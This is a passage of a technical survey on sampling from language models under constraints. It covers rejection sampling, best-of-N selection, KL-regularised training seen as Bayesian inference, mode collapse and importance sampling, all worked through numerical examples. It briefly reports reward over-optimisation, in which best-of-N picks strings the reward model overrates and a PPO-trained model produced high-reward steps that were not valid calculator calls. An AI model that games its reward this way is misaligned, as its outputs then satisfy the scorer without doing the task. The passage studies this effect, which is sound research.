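p(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y) / Z

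which is the posterior probability of y.

The expected number of drafts, D, follows from a similar argument. The program always generates one draft, and with probability 1 − Z that draft fails and the program starts over, so D = 1 + (1 − Z)D, which gives D = 1/Z. In the running example this is 1/0.17, or about 5.9 drafts per accepted string. Some runs take much longer, and a 95% chance of at least one valid string requires 17 drafts. No fixed number of drafts guarantees success, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out.

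The expected number of drafts is the exponential of the posterior's KL divergence from the prior, since that divergence is −log Z. In the example, the divergence is 1.77, so rejection sampling needs exp(1.77), or about 5.9, drafts on average. Each further 0.69 of divergence doubles that number. Rejection sampling therefore works well when the model often satisfies the constraint anyway, but becomes impractical when it almost never does.

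With graded scores, the program accepts a string with probability φ(y)/c, where c is an upper bound on the scores. It then needs c/Z drafts on average to get an accepted string. When the running example also includes the sentiment classifier, Z is 0.066, so with c = 1 it needs about 15 drafts. Setting c to 0.6, the highest score any string gets, reduces this to about 9.

Filtering whole strings requires only a checker for finished strings, which can be any program. The checker runs once per draft instead of on thousands of possible next tokens. Drafts are independent, so they can be generated in parallel. If the checker can also recognise a prefix that has no valid completion, the program can abandon the draft there, which saves tokens without changing the distribution of accepted strings.

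Filtering also needs fewer drafts as models improve. If OpenAI's model had the same 93% chance of success on every schema, filtering would need only 1.08 drafts on average, and its output would follow the posterior exactly. But with the same average success rate, filtering could need far more drafts if a few schemas are very difficult. Suppose the model succeeds 99% of the time on 94% of schemas and once in a thousand attempts on the other 6%. Its average success rate is still 93%, but filtering now needs about 61 drafts on average, nearly all of them for the difficult schemas.

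Long outputs are difficult for the same reason. If a text has 50 parts and each independently has a 90% chance of being valid, Z is 0.005 and filtering takes almost 200 drafts on average. Loula and colleagues object that such methods ignore information available during generation. A program may detect an error in the third line of every draft, but rejection sampling does not use this information to generate the next one.

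### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection draws a fixed number of strings, N, from the model, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model is usually a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, or whether the answer is correct.

With a yes-or-no score and ties broken at random, best-of-N is rejection sampling with a limit on the number of drafts. It returns a sample from the posterior unless all N drafts fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴺ. With graded scores, it returns the highest-scoring draft instead of sampling from the posterior. In the running example with sentiment, "light rain" scores 0.6, "cold rain" 0.2 and the two "beer" strings 0. Best-of-N returns "light rain" whenever it appears among the drafts, which happens 57% of the time with N = 10 and 98% with N = 50, whereas the posterior probability of "light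 rain" is 73% regardless of N.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If the classifier gave "light rain" 0.21 instead of 0.6, best-of-N would return the same strings, whereas the posterior probability of "light rain" would fall to 48%. Ignoring the size of the scores can be an advantage, because many reward models have no meaningful scale. Best-of-N also suits users who want a single good answer, such as a solution to a maths problem, rather than a representative sample. Posterior sampling is designed to return lower-scoring strings some of the time.

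Reward models make mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring string favors those the reward model overrates most. Suppose the model writes a worthless string once in a thousand drafts, and the reward model wrongly gives it the top score. Best-of-N returns this string 1% of the time with N = 10, 63% of the time with N = 1,000, and more than 99% of the time with N = 5,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general theory. They distinguish the true quality of an answer from the reward model's estimate, and write ε² for the average squared error of the estimate on the model's own outputs. They compare an algorithm's average quality with that of some better distribution π, which is ideal but unknown. How hard it is to match π depends on its coverage coefficient:

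C = Σ π(y) × π(y) / p(y)

C is the average, over strings drawn from π, of the ratio of a string's probability under π to its probability under the model. If π is the posterior for a yes-or-no constraint, that ratio is always 1/Z, so C is the expected number of strings rejection sampling must draw from the model to get one that satisfies the constraint.

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm that relies on sampling from the model and querying the reward model can always get closer to π than √C × ε/4, however much computation it uses. For best-of-N they prove an upper bound on the shortfall. For qualities between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

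C/N + √N × ε

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger set of drafts is more likely to include a good one. The second term rises because of the reward model's errors. A given string has N chances to appear among N drafts, so best-of-N can return it at most N times as often as the model would write it. The average squared error on the returned strings can therefore be up to N times ε².

The best choice of N is about (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 drafts and a shortfall of about 0.2, compared with about 0.03 for the best possible algorithm. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N actually gets worse as N grows, and others in which no choice of N closes the gap. In practice, a user doesn't know C or ε for a particular prompt, so they can't tell when to stop.

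If the ratio π(y)/p(y) is never much larger than its average, best-of-N does much better and is close to optimal when N is chosen well. This condition holds for a yes-or-no constraint because the ratio is constant. The theory is therefore an argument against best-of-N mainly when quality is a matter of degree.

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose is itself a way of sampling from a reweighted prior. Its target is

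P(y) = p(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where r(y) is the reward model's score, β controls how cautious the algorithm is, and λ is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates λ from a batch of drafts and then uses rejection sampling. For a suitable β it matches the best possible shortfall up to a constant, and more drafts do not weaken this guarantee. The potential matters, however. The more common choice, exp(r(y)/β), can fail to match the best possible shortfall for any β, and rejection sampling from it can take a number of drafts that grows exponentially with 1/β. The theory thus favours reweighting the prior over picking the maximum, but not with every potential.

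In experiments, over-optimisation depended heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues had the small model Phi-3-Mini write 8,192 answers to each of a set of school maths problems. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than the unaided model, while the cautious algorithm matched it. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious algorithm by 12.4%. The comparison gives the cautious algorithm an advantage, because the researchers tuned β but kept N at 8,192.

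### Reranking masked strings

Generating several strings with a mask and then reranking them by score avoids wasting any, but it does not lead to the posterior. In the running example without the sentiment classifier, every masked string ends in "rain" and scores 1, so reranking cannot distinguish between them. "Cold rain" still comes out 90% of the time and "light rain" 10%, however many strings the program draws.

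Graded scores do not solve the problem. Suppose we give "cold rain" a sentiment score of 0.2 and "light rain" 0.6, then choose among a large number of masked strings with probabilities proportional to their scores instead of taking the highest. "Cold rain" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "light rain" 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so we choose "cold rain" 75% of the time, although its posterior probability is only 27%. The score measures how well a string meets the requirement, not how much the mask inflated the string's probability. Undoing the inflation requires multiplying each string's weight by L₁ × L₂ × …, which importance sampling does when it uses masking as its proposal.

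### Repairing the mask

A masking program can also backtrack, deleting tokens it has already written. A programmer who finds that "matrix_rank" no longer exists deletes "matrix_" and starts again. Li and colleagues designed their algorithm, AdapTrack, to do the same with the right probability. For every prefix it has visited, AdapTrack keeps an estimate of the chance that the model would go on to write something valid. The estimate is 1 until AdapTrack has checked the next tokens, and falls as it finds invalid ones.

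Suppose AdapTrack starts the running example with "cold", which had a probability of 0.9. It finds that "beer" is invalid and lowers its estimate for "cold" to 0.1. The estimate for "light" is still 1, so the corrected probability of "cold" is

0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.474

AdapTrack now keeps "cold" with probability 0.474/0.9 = 0.526 and otherwise goes back and writes "light". If it goes back, it finds that "light beer" is also invalid, lowers its estimate for "light" to 0.8 and has a small chance of returning to "cold". The probabilities of all the routes to "cold rain" add up to exactly its posterior probability, 0.529.

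Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack preserves the model's probability ratios among the strings it has explored. They also measured the KL divergence of its output from the unconstrained model on four kinds of task, including parsing sentences and writing short formal programs. The posterior's divergence from the model is the same whichever method is used, so if one method's output diverges less from the model than another's, it is closer to the posterior by the same amount. The average divergence from the model was 11.46 for plain masking and 9.97 for AdapTrack. AdapTrack made almost no difference on one of the tasks, writing formulas about binary numbers.

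AdapTrack helped most with choosing functions from software libraries. Li and colleagues collected 419 functions from the first version of TensorFlow that the second version keeps under longer names. With the second version's names as the constraint, the model DeepSeek Coder chose the right function 11% of the time under masking and 51% with AdapTrack, which needed about 60% more calls to the language model. They designed this test to expose the flaw in masking. On real GitHub files, selected because they call these functions, the best relative improvement was from 30% to 41%, with a different model. On general programming problems, the relative gains were at most 8%.

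Özgü and colleagues avoid backtracking by learning the correction in advance. They have the model write 1,000 unconstrained texts for each grammar and record which are valid. A small statistical model then learns to predict validity from the parser's current state and the next token, and the program multiplies each permitted token's probability by this prediction. The prediction approximates the expected future score ψ*, which would make token-by-token generation exact. On the 14 grammars for logical formulas, the correction reduced the average KL divergence by a factor of four to five, at nearly the speed of plain masking. But the training data come from the unconstrained model, so the method needs a constraint that the model already satisfies fairly often. If Z is one in a million, a thousand texts will almost certainly contain no valid example.

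## The case for training the model towards the posterior

Training changes the model's parameters so that it writes text with the desired property without masking or filtering, which leave the parameters unchanged and correct the output at every use. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which in its most common form approximates a posterior. The model writes strings, a reward function r(y) scores them, and a training program makes high-scoring strings more probable. The reward may come from a reward model or from a verifier, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

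### From rewards to a posterior

Let Q be the distribution of the model in training. Maximising the average reward alone has a degenerate solution, because if one string has the highest reward, the best Q writes nothing else. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward function. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model p:

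J(Q) = (average of r(y) under Q) − β KL(Q ‖ p)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best Q, define a target with the potential exp(r(y)/β):

P(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The KL divergence of Q from this target is the average, under Q, of log Q(y) − log p(y) − r(y)/β + log Z. The first two terms average to KL(Q ‖ p), so

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ p) − (average of r(y) under Q)/β + log Z = log Z − J(Q)/β

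Z does not depend on Q, so maximising J is the same as minimising KL(Q ‖ P). This divergence is zero only when Q = P, which makes P the unique optimum.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. This interpretation is literal if β is 1 and r(y) is the log probability that y is inoffensive, because exp(r(y)) is then the probability that y is inoffensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the mathematics was already known in research on control as inference.

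In the running example, suppose a string earns a reward of 1 if it ends in "rain" and 0 otherwise. The target ends in "rain" 36% of the time with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.5 and 97% with β = 0.2. "Cold rain" stays 9/8 times as probable as "light rain" at every β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β approaches zero, the target approaches the original model conditioned on the string being valid, which is the posterior for the yes-or-no constraint. Dymetman also warns that β is hard to interpret. For 90% of the target's strings to be valid, β must be 0.23 if 10% of the original model's strings are valid, but 0.45 if half are.

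### Paying the cost once

If Z is 0.005, rejection sampling needs 200 drafts on average for every string it returns, and this number doesn't fall with use. A trained model needs only one draft per string. If training takes as much compute as ten million drafts, it saves compute overall after about 50,000 outputs. *Proof Flow* (2024), which concerns models that write formal proofs, describes this as moving the computation from each use to training, where all later uses share it. Statisticians call this amortised inference.

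Training also removes the need to score anything when the model is used, so the reward can come from a slow proof checker or from human raters. The model can learn to plan ahead, for instance by starting with "light" more often when the text must end in "rain". It can also apply what it learned to new prompts, whereas a sampler without learned components must start over for each prompt, because every prompt has its own posterior and Z.

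These savings depend on using the same kind of constraint many times. A developer whose customers each use their own schema cannot train a model for each one. Training also doesn't guarantee valid output. Kim and colleagues observe that fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so a trained model can still write any invalid string that the original could.

### Dropped modes

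Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target from approximating it. Training can fail to approximate even the right target, and how it fails depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

The penalised objective minimises KL(Q ‖ P), which is an average over strings that the trained model writes. A string it never writes contributes nothing, even if the posterior gives that string a high probability. KL(P ‖ Q) is an average over the posterior's strings, so it also counts those the model omits. Suppose a trained model writes "cold rain" 99.9% of the time and "light rain" 0.1%, when the posterior probabilities are 52.9% and 47.1%. KL(Q ‖ P) is only 0.63, but KL(P ‖ Q) is 2.56, and it would be infinite if the model never wrote "light rain". Researchers call this kind of omission mode dropping, where a mode is a region of high probability, such as one way of solving a problem.

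A small β makes mode dropping more likely. In the running example with β = 0.01, suppose one imperfect model keeps the right proportions between the two "rain" strings but ends in "beer" 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.99 and its divergence from the original model is 1.70, so J = 0.973. A second model always writes "cold rain", with a reward of 1 and a divergence of 2.41, so J = 0.976. The second model has the higher J, so training favours it, although the first is much more like the posterior. A model that matched the target exactly would have a higher J than either, 0.982, but a real model may be unable to represent the target.

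Dymetman demonstrates this with strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which are valid if the first and last digits agree. The trained model chooses each digit based only on the preceding one, so it has no access to the first digit when it writes the last. With β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and with β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. The model of the same kind that minimises KL(P ‖ Q) is much closer to the posterior, but only 39% of the strings it writes are valid, compared with 35% for the original model.

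Something similar happens to large models. Dymetman cites several studies in which training with verifiers made a model's first answer more accurate but reduced its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, sometimes to below that of the original model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes this drop to the direction of the divergence.

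*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. It argues that if a model is flexible enough to match the target, minimising the divergence in either direction leads to the target, and that the target itself is often the problem. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two strings' probabilities by exp(100), or about 10⁴³. With equal rewards, a correct answer that was rare in the original model remains just as rare relative to the other correct answers. The paper's remedy is to adjust the rewards so that all good answers become equally probable. This deliberately abandons the posterior, which is meant to preserve the original model's proportions.

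A model that can represent the posterior exactly can still collapse during training. This happened with a small β when Dymetman let the model condition on both preceding digits, because the model reached a solution with few strings before it got near the posterior. Starting from a model already trained with a larger β made the collapse much less severe.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to the average reward itself. The KL penalty only opposes this pressure, so the paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that several implementations of the penalty contain programming errors and do not produce the intended gradient, so these programs may not be optimising J at all.

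### Objectives that aim at the posterior

The direct way to minimise KL(P ‖ Q) is to sample from the posterior and train the model to imitate the samples. Rejection sampling can supply these, but it is slow when Z is small. The distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Khalifa and colleagues used, instead draws strings from the model being trained and weights each by P(y)/Q(y). As the model improves, more of its strings are valid and training speeds up. Kim and colleagues shorten the slow early phase by starting from a model already prompted to produce text with the property.

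Reversing the penalty in J does not have this effect. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing KL(Q ‖ p) with KL(p ‖ Q) changes the optimum to βp(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This distribution differs from P, so training towards it does not minimise KL(P ‖ Q).

Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences that runs from KL(P ‖ Q) at α = 0 to KL(Q ‖ P) at α = 1. In effect, each sampled string receives the reward

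(P(y)/Q(y))^(1−α) − 1

For the model that writes "light rain" 0.1% of the time, α = 0 gives "light rain" a reward of about 470 and "cold rain" −0.47, so training strongly favours the rare string. With α = 0.99, the rewards are 0.06 and −0.01, while any invalid string gets −1, so the reward depends almost entirely on validity. The large rewards at low α make training noisy because they occur rarely, so Kruszewski and colleagues cap them.

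In tests on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, models trained with low values of α solved the highest share of theorems in 256 attempts, while those trained with high values solved the highest share in one. A user who can check many attempts therefore benefits from a model that covers the posterior, but a user who needs a single answer may prefer one that has dropped modes.

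Two other methods from 2026 are also designed to preserve variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates KL(P ‖ Q) within groups of sampled answers, which avoids estimating Z. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty that compares the original and trained models only on their correct answers. In its experiments, this penalty preserved more of the different kinds of correct answer the original model gave than four alternatives did at similar accuracy.

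Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, avoid Z in another way, using generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a method for training a model to produce objects in proportion to a score. Let R(y) = p(y)φ(y), and let s′ be a string that extends a shorter string s. If the model matches the posterior, its probabilities of writing exactly s and exactly s′ must have the ratio R(s)/R(s′). Both probabilities include the cost of reaching s, which cancels, as does Z. The training program therefore minimises

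( log [ R(s) × Q(s′ | s) × Q(EOS | s′) ] − log [ R(s′) × Q(EOS | s) ] )²

where Q(s′ | s) is the probability of continuing from s to s′. A perfect model makes this zero for every pair. The strings need not come from the current model, so the program can reuse old ones and known good examples.

In a first demonstration, Hu and colleagues asked a model for random integers up to 100. The KL divergence of its answers from the uniform distribution was 3.37, and GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an equal reward for every valid number left the answers heavily skewed. An equal reward does not penalize skew, and with a KL penalty the correct target would preserve it, so the comparison mainly reflects the choice of target.

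Their arithmetic experiment is more informative. The model had to write intermediate steps for a calculator, and the posterior was over steps that lead to the right answer. After GFlowNet training with 50 worked examples and 1,000 problems with answers only, the model solved 95% of new three-number problems, compared with 72% after imitating worked examples and 31% after training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On five-number problems, which were longer than any in training, the models solved 41%, 13% and 6% respectively. PPO had found steps that earned high rewards but were not valid calculator calls. In classifying film reviews as subjective or objective, however, GFlowNet training beat ordinary supervised training by 7 points with ten labelled examples but was 2 points behind with fifty. All these models had at most six billion parameters,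 and accuracy does not show how closely a model matches the posterior.

### Measuring the distance to the posterior

Measuring that match requires log Z. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues enclose log Z between two bounds, using the importance weight w(y) = p(y)φ(y)/Q(y). Since w(y) = Z × P(y)/Q(y), averaging its logarithm under each distribution gives

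average of log w under Q = log Z − KL(Q ‖ P)

average of log w under P = log Z + KL(P ‖ Q)

The first average is a lower bound on log Z, and the second is an upper bound. We can tighten the lower bound by drawing M strings from Q and averaging their weights before taking the logarithm. The same procedure tightens the upper bound if one of the M strings is replaced by an exact sample from the posterior. Both bounds hold on average over many repetitions, and they converge on log Z as M grows.

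Suppose a trained model writes "cold rain" 90% of the time and "light rain" 10%. The weights are 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 and 0.08/0.1 = 0.8.

| Strings per estimate (M) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.09 | −1.32 |
| 2 | −2.01 | −1.49 |
| 10 | −1.85 | −1.70 |

The true value is log 0.17 = −1.77. In the first row, the lower bound is 0.32 below it and the upper bound 0.45 above it, so KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.32 and KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.45.

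Detecting dropped modes requires the upper bound. If a model always writes "cold rain", every weight is 0.09 and the lower bound stays at log 0.09 = −2.41 for any M, so the estimates agree even though they are all wrong. An exact posterior sample reveals the error if it is "light rain", which this model cannot write.

Exact posterior samples are difficult to obtain. Zhao and colleagues obtain some by rejection sampling. For filling gaps in a text, they let the original model write a whole passage and treat its last ten tokens as the required ending, which makes the preceding tokens an exact posterior sample for that ending. They also derive bounds for sequential Monte Carlo, which weights and copies partial strings, by keeping the exact sample through every round of copying. In a search for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, importance sampling from the original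 model usually found none, so its lower bound was useless. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned shaping functions eventually brought the lower and upper bounds together.

With log Z known closely, Zhao and colleagues compared PPO, which minimises KL(Q ‖ P), with DPG, which minimises KL(P ‖ Q):

| Task | PPO: KL(Q ‖ P) | PPO: KL(P ‖ Q) | DPG: KL(Q ‖ P) | DPG: KL(P ‖ Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
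| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Filling gaps | 19.37 | 14.07 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

On toxic stories, each method did better on the divergence it minimises. On the other two tasks, DPG was closer to the posterior by both divergences, so the choice of objective does not fully explain the results. On the gap-filling task, DPG could train on exact posterior samples, while PPO learned only from its own output. None of the trained models matched the posterior, even though the models were small and their outputs were short.

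### A trained model as a proposal

A model that misses the posterior can still make it cheaper to sample. Kim and colleagues train a model towards the posterior and then discard its invalid strings. If A is the share of strings they keep and Q′ the distribution of those strings, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(P ‖ Q′) − log A

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so bringing KL(P ‖ Q) close to zero makes the filter both efficient and accurate.

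Filtering does not correct the proportions among valid strings, however. Suppose a trained model writes "cold rain" 60% of the time, "light rain" 20% and strings ending in "beer" the other 20%. The filter keeps four strings in five, but "cold rain" is still three times as common as "light rain", while the posterior ratio is nine to eight. Importance weights correct this. They are 0.09/0.6 = 0.15 for "cold rain" and 0.08/0.2 = 0.4 for "light rain", so the weighted shares are 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which match the posterior ratio.

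## The case for importance sampling: draw from a proposal and reweight

Masked and trained models generate strings with little computation, but in the wrong proportions. Importance sampling corrects the proportions afterwards. It draws strings from a convenient distribution Q, called the proposal, and gives each string a weight that compensates for how often Q produces it.

### The algorithm

The proposal can be any distribution that the program can sample from and whose probabilities it can compute, such as a masked model, a trained model or the prior itself. Xefteri and colleagues describe the procedure for language models:

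1. Draw M strings independently from Q.
2. Compute the importance weight of each string, w(y) = p(y)φ(y)/Q(y).
3. Average the M weights. This average, written Ẑ, is an estimate of Z.
4. Divide each weight by the sum of all M weights. The results add up to 1 and approximate the posterior. If a string appears several times, its shares add up.
5. Draw the output from the M strings, using these shares as probabilities.

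The program never needs the true Z, because any constant factor in the weights cancels in step 4.

In the running example, the string must end in "rain" and the proposal is masking. Masking writes "cold rain" with probability 0.9 and "light rain" with probability 0.1, so their weights are 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 and 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. If the program draws "cold rain" nine times and "light rain" once, the weights add up to 9 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.7, so Ẑ is 1.7/10 = 0.17. "Cold rain" has 0.9/1.7 = 0.529 of the total weight and "light rain" has 0.8/1.7 = 0.471, which are the exact posterior probabilities. This nine-to-one split is the most likely result of ten draws, but it happens only 39% of the time.

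### Why the average weight estimates Z

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions is the true value. For a single string drawn from Q, the expected weight is

Σ Q(y) × p(y)φ(y)/Q(y) = Σ p(y)φ(y) = Z

and the average of M such weights has the same expected value. Cancelling Q(y) is valid as long as Q can produce every string that has positive posterior probability. In the example, the expected weight is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

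An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one run. With a single string, Ẑ is 0.1 in 90% of runs and 0.8 in the other 10%, so it is usually too low, and the occasional high values bring its average up to the true value. Even with ten strings, all ten are "cold rain" in 35% of runs, and Ẑ is still 0.1.

Owen (2018) warns in the lecture *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. For example, take the model that writes only the letter "a" and stops with probability 1/2 at each step. Let φ be 1 for every string, so that Z is 1, and let the proposal stop with probability 3/4. A string of n letters then has a weight of (2/3) × 2ⁿ. The expected weight is 1, which equals Z, but the expected squared weight is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + …, with one term for each length, so the variance is infinite. This happens because the proposal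 writes long strings too rarely, which gives them very large weights. The average weight still converges to Z, and *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) proves error bounds for a finite number of samples that hold even when the variance is infinite.

### Why small sets give a biased posterior

The estimated posterior probability of a string is a fraction. Its numerator is the total weight of that string's copies divided by M, and its denominator is Ẑ. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove that both are unbiased, the numerator for p(y)φ(y) and the denominator for Z. The fraction itself is biased, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. With M = 2 in the running example, there are only three possible sets:

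| Strings drawn | Probability | Numerator for "cold rain" | Ẑ | Estimated probability of "cold rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cold rain" twice | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| one of each | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.111 |
| "light rain" twice | 0.01 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The numerator and Ẑ are both correct on average, and the ratio of their averages is the posterior probability, 0.529. But a program that divides them separately in each run returns "cold rain" 83% of the time. With M = 1, the only string drawn has a share of 1 regardless of its weight, so the program returns "cold rain" 90% of the time, the same as masking.

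Repeating the procedure does not remove the bias. A thousand separate runs with two strings each still return "cold rain" about 830 times, but pooling the 2,000 strings into one set gives an estimate close to 0.529. A program that has to combine separate runs can weight each run's estimate by its Ẑ. With the table's values, this gives (0.81 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.45 × 0.111)/0.17, which is 0.529.

As M grows, the numerator converges to p(y)φ(y) and Ẑ to Z, by the law of large numbers, so their ratio converges to the posterior probability. Statisticians call such an estimate consistent. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, show how fast the bias disappears. Let f(y) be the quantity whose posterior average F we want. Under mild conditions on the weights, the bias is approximately

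−(1/M) × Σ Q(y) × (P(y)/Q(y))² × (f(y) − F)

To get the bias in the probability of "cold rain", let f be 1 for "cold rain" and 0 for "light rain", so F is 0.529. The formula gives a bias of 1.03/M, or about 0.10 for ten strings and 0.01 for a hundred.

When the user wants a single string, there is another way to use the same draws. Independent Metropolis–Hastings starts with one string from the proposal and considers the others in turn. It replaces the current string y with the next one, y′, with probability w(y′)/w(y), or with certainty if y′ has the higher weight. After the last draw it returns the current string. Deligiannidis and colleagues conclude that, in some generality, this has a smaller bias than choosing from the weighted set. In the running example, the two methods return "cold rain" with these probabilities:

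| Strings drawn | Importance sampling | Independent Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| 10 | 0.633 | 0.573 |
| 100 | 0.540 | 0.529 |

If the weights have an upper bound, the bias of Metropolis–Hastings shrinks exponentially with the number of draws M, while that of importance sampling shrinks only in proportion to 1/M. The draws are independent in both methods, so a program can generate them in parallel. Importance sampling is better for estimating averages, such as the share of valid programs that pass a test, because with many draws its estimates vary no more than those of Metropolis–Hastings, and usually less.

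Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that the output distribution's KL divergence from the proposal is never larger than the posterior's. In the example, the output's divergence from the masked distribution is zero for one string, 0.02 for two and 0.25 for ten, while the posterior's is 0.45. With a small set, the output therefore stays close to the proposal. This is a drawback if the proposal is a masked model, because the model's distortions largely remain. It is an advantage if the proposal is the prior. When the potential is also exp(r(y)/β), the method is called Soft Best-of-N, and the theorem guarantees that the output's KL divergence from the original model is no larger than the posterior's. As β approaches zero, Soft Best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N selection.

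The final draw is needed because always returning the string with the highest weight would not sample from the posterior. When the proposal is the prior, the weight is the score, so this too would be best-of-N selection. For other proposals, a high weight means that a string is more common under the posterior than under the proposal, but the string can still be rare under the posterior. In the running example, the program would return "light rain" whenever it appeared in the set, which happens 65% of the time with ten strings and almost always with a hundred, although its posterior probability is 47%.

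### Computing the weights token by token

Both p(y) and Q(y) are products of next-token probabilities, so a program can compute the weight as it generates each string, a method called sequential importance sampling. The program starts each string with a weight of 1. Whenever it draws a token x after the text s, it multiplies the weight by p(x | s)/Q(x | s). When it draws EOS, it also multiplies the weight by φ(y). Chan and colleagues show that the final weight equals the weight computed from the whole string.

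With masking as the proposal, "cold" has a probability of 0.9 under both the model and the mask, so the weight stays at 1. "Rain" then has a probability of 0.1 under the model but 1 under the mask, so the weight falls to 0.1. If the first word is "light" instead, the second word has a probability of 0.8 under the model and 1 under the mask, so the weight is 0.8.

Multiplying probabilities directly fails for longer texts. The sentence "There is always a chance" has a prior probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so thirty independent sentences like it would have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁷⁶. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and the computer would round the product to zero. Programs therefore store log weights and update them by addition:

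log w ← log w + log p(x | s) − log Q(x | s)

Normalising the weights requires exponentiating the log weights, which can also underflow. Suppose two strings have log weights of −800 and −802. Both weights are too small to represent, but only their ratio matters, so the program first subtracts the larger log weight from each. This gives 0 and −2, whose exponentials are 1 and 0.135, and the normalised weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

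The method so far uses the score φ only once a string is complete. Sequential Monte Carlo also uses early signs of a low score by copying promising partial strings and dropping the others.

### Masking as the proposal

When the proposal is a masked model, the weight has a particularly simple form. Recall that Q(y) = p(y)/(L₁ × L₂ × …), where each L is the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step. Dividing p(y)φ(y) by this cancels p(y) and leaves

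w(y) = L₁ × L₂ × … × φ(y)

Loula and colleagues divide the potential into a part that can be computed quickly enough to build into the mask and a part that cannot. If the mask enforces a yes-or-no check, every masked string passes it, so φ(y) in the formula reduces to the remaining, slower score. Correcting for the mask takes almost no extra computation, because the program already computes each L to rescale the permitted tokens. It has to evaluate the slower score only once per finished string, instead of on every possible next token.

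A string's weight is low if the mask removed a lot of probability. After "mortg" in the five-letter example, the permitted tokens have a tiny total probability, so the string's weight becomes tiny too. If another string in the set avoids such dead ends, the program will almost certainly return that one. If every string reaches a dead end, the program still has to return one of them.

The correction can be large. In the code model of Li and colleagues, masking raised the probability of the wrong function, "matrix_power", from 0.20% to 57.70%, so its weight is 0.0020/0.577, or about 0.0035. The probability of the correct function hardly changed from its original 19%, so its weight is close to 1. In a set with six copies of the wrong function and two of the correct one, the correct function would therefore receive 99% of their combined weight. But about one in eight sets of ten samples contains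 no copy of the correct function, and reweighting cannot recover it from those sets.

The formula also corrects the reranking of masked strings. If the sentiment scores are 0.2 for "cold rain" and 0.6 for "light rain", the correct weights are 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In a large masked set, 90% of the strings are "cold rain", and these weights give them a total share of (0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.48) ≈ 27%, which is the posterior probability of "cold rain". Weighting by sentiment score alone gives them 75%.

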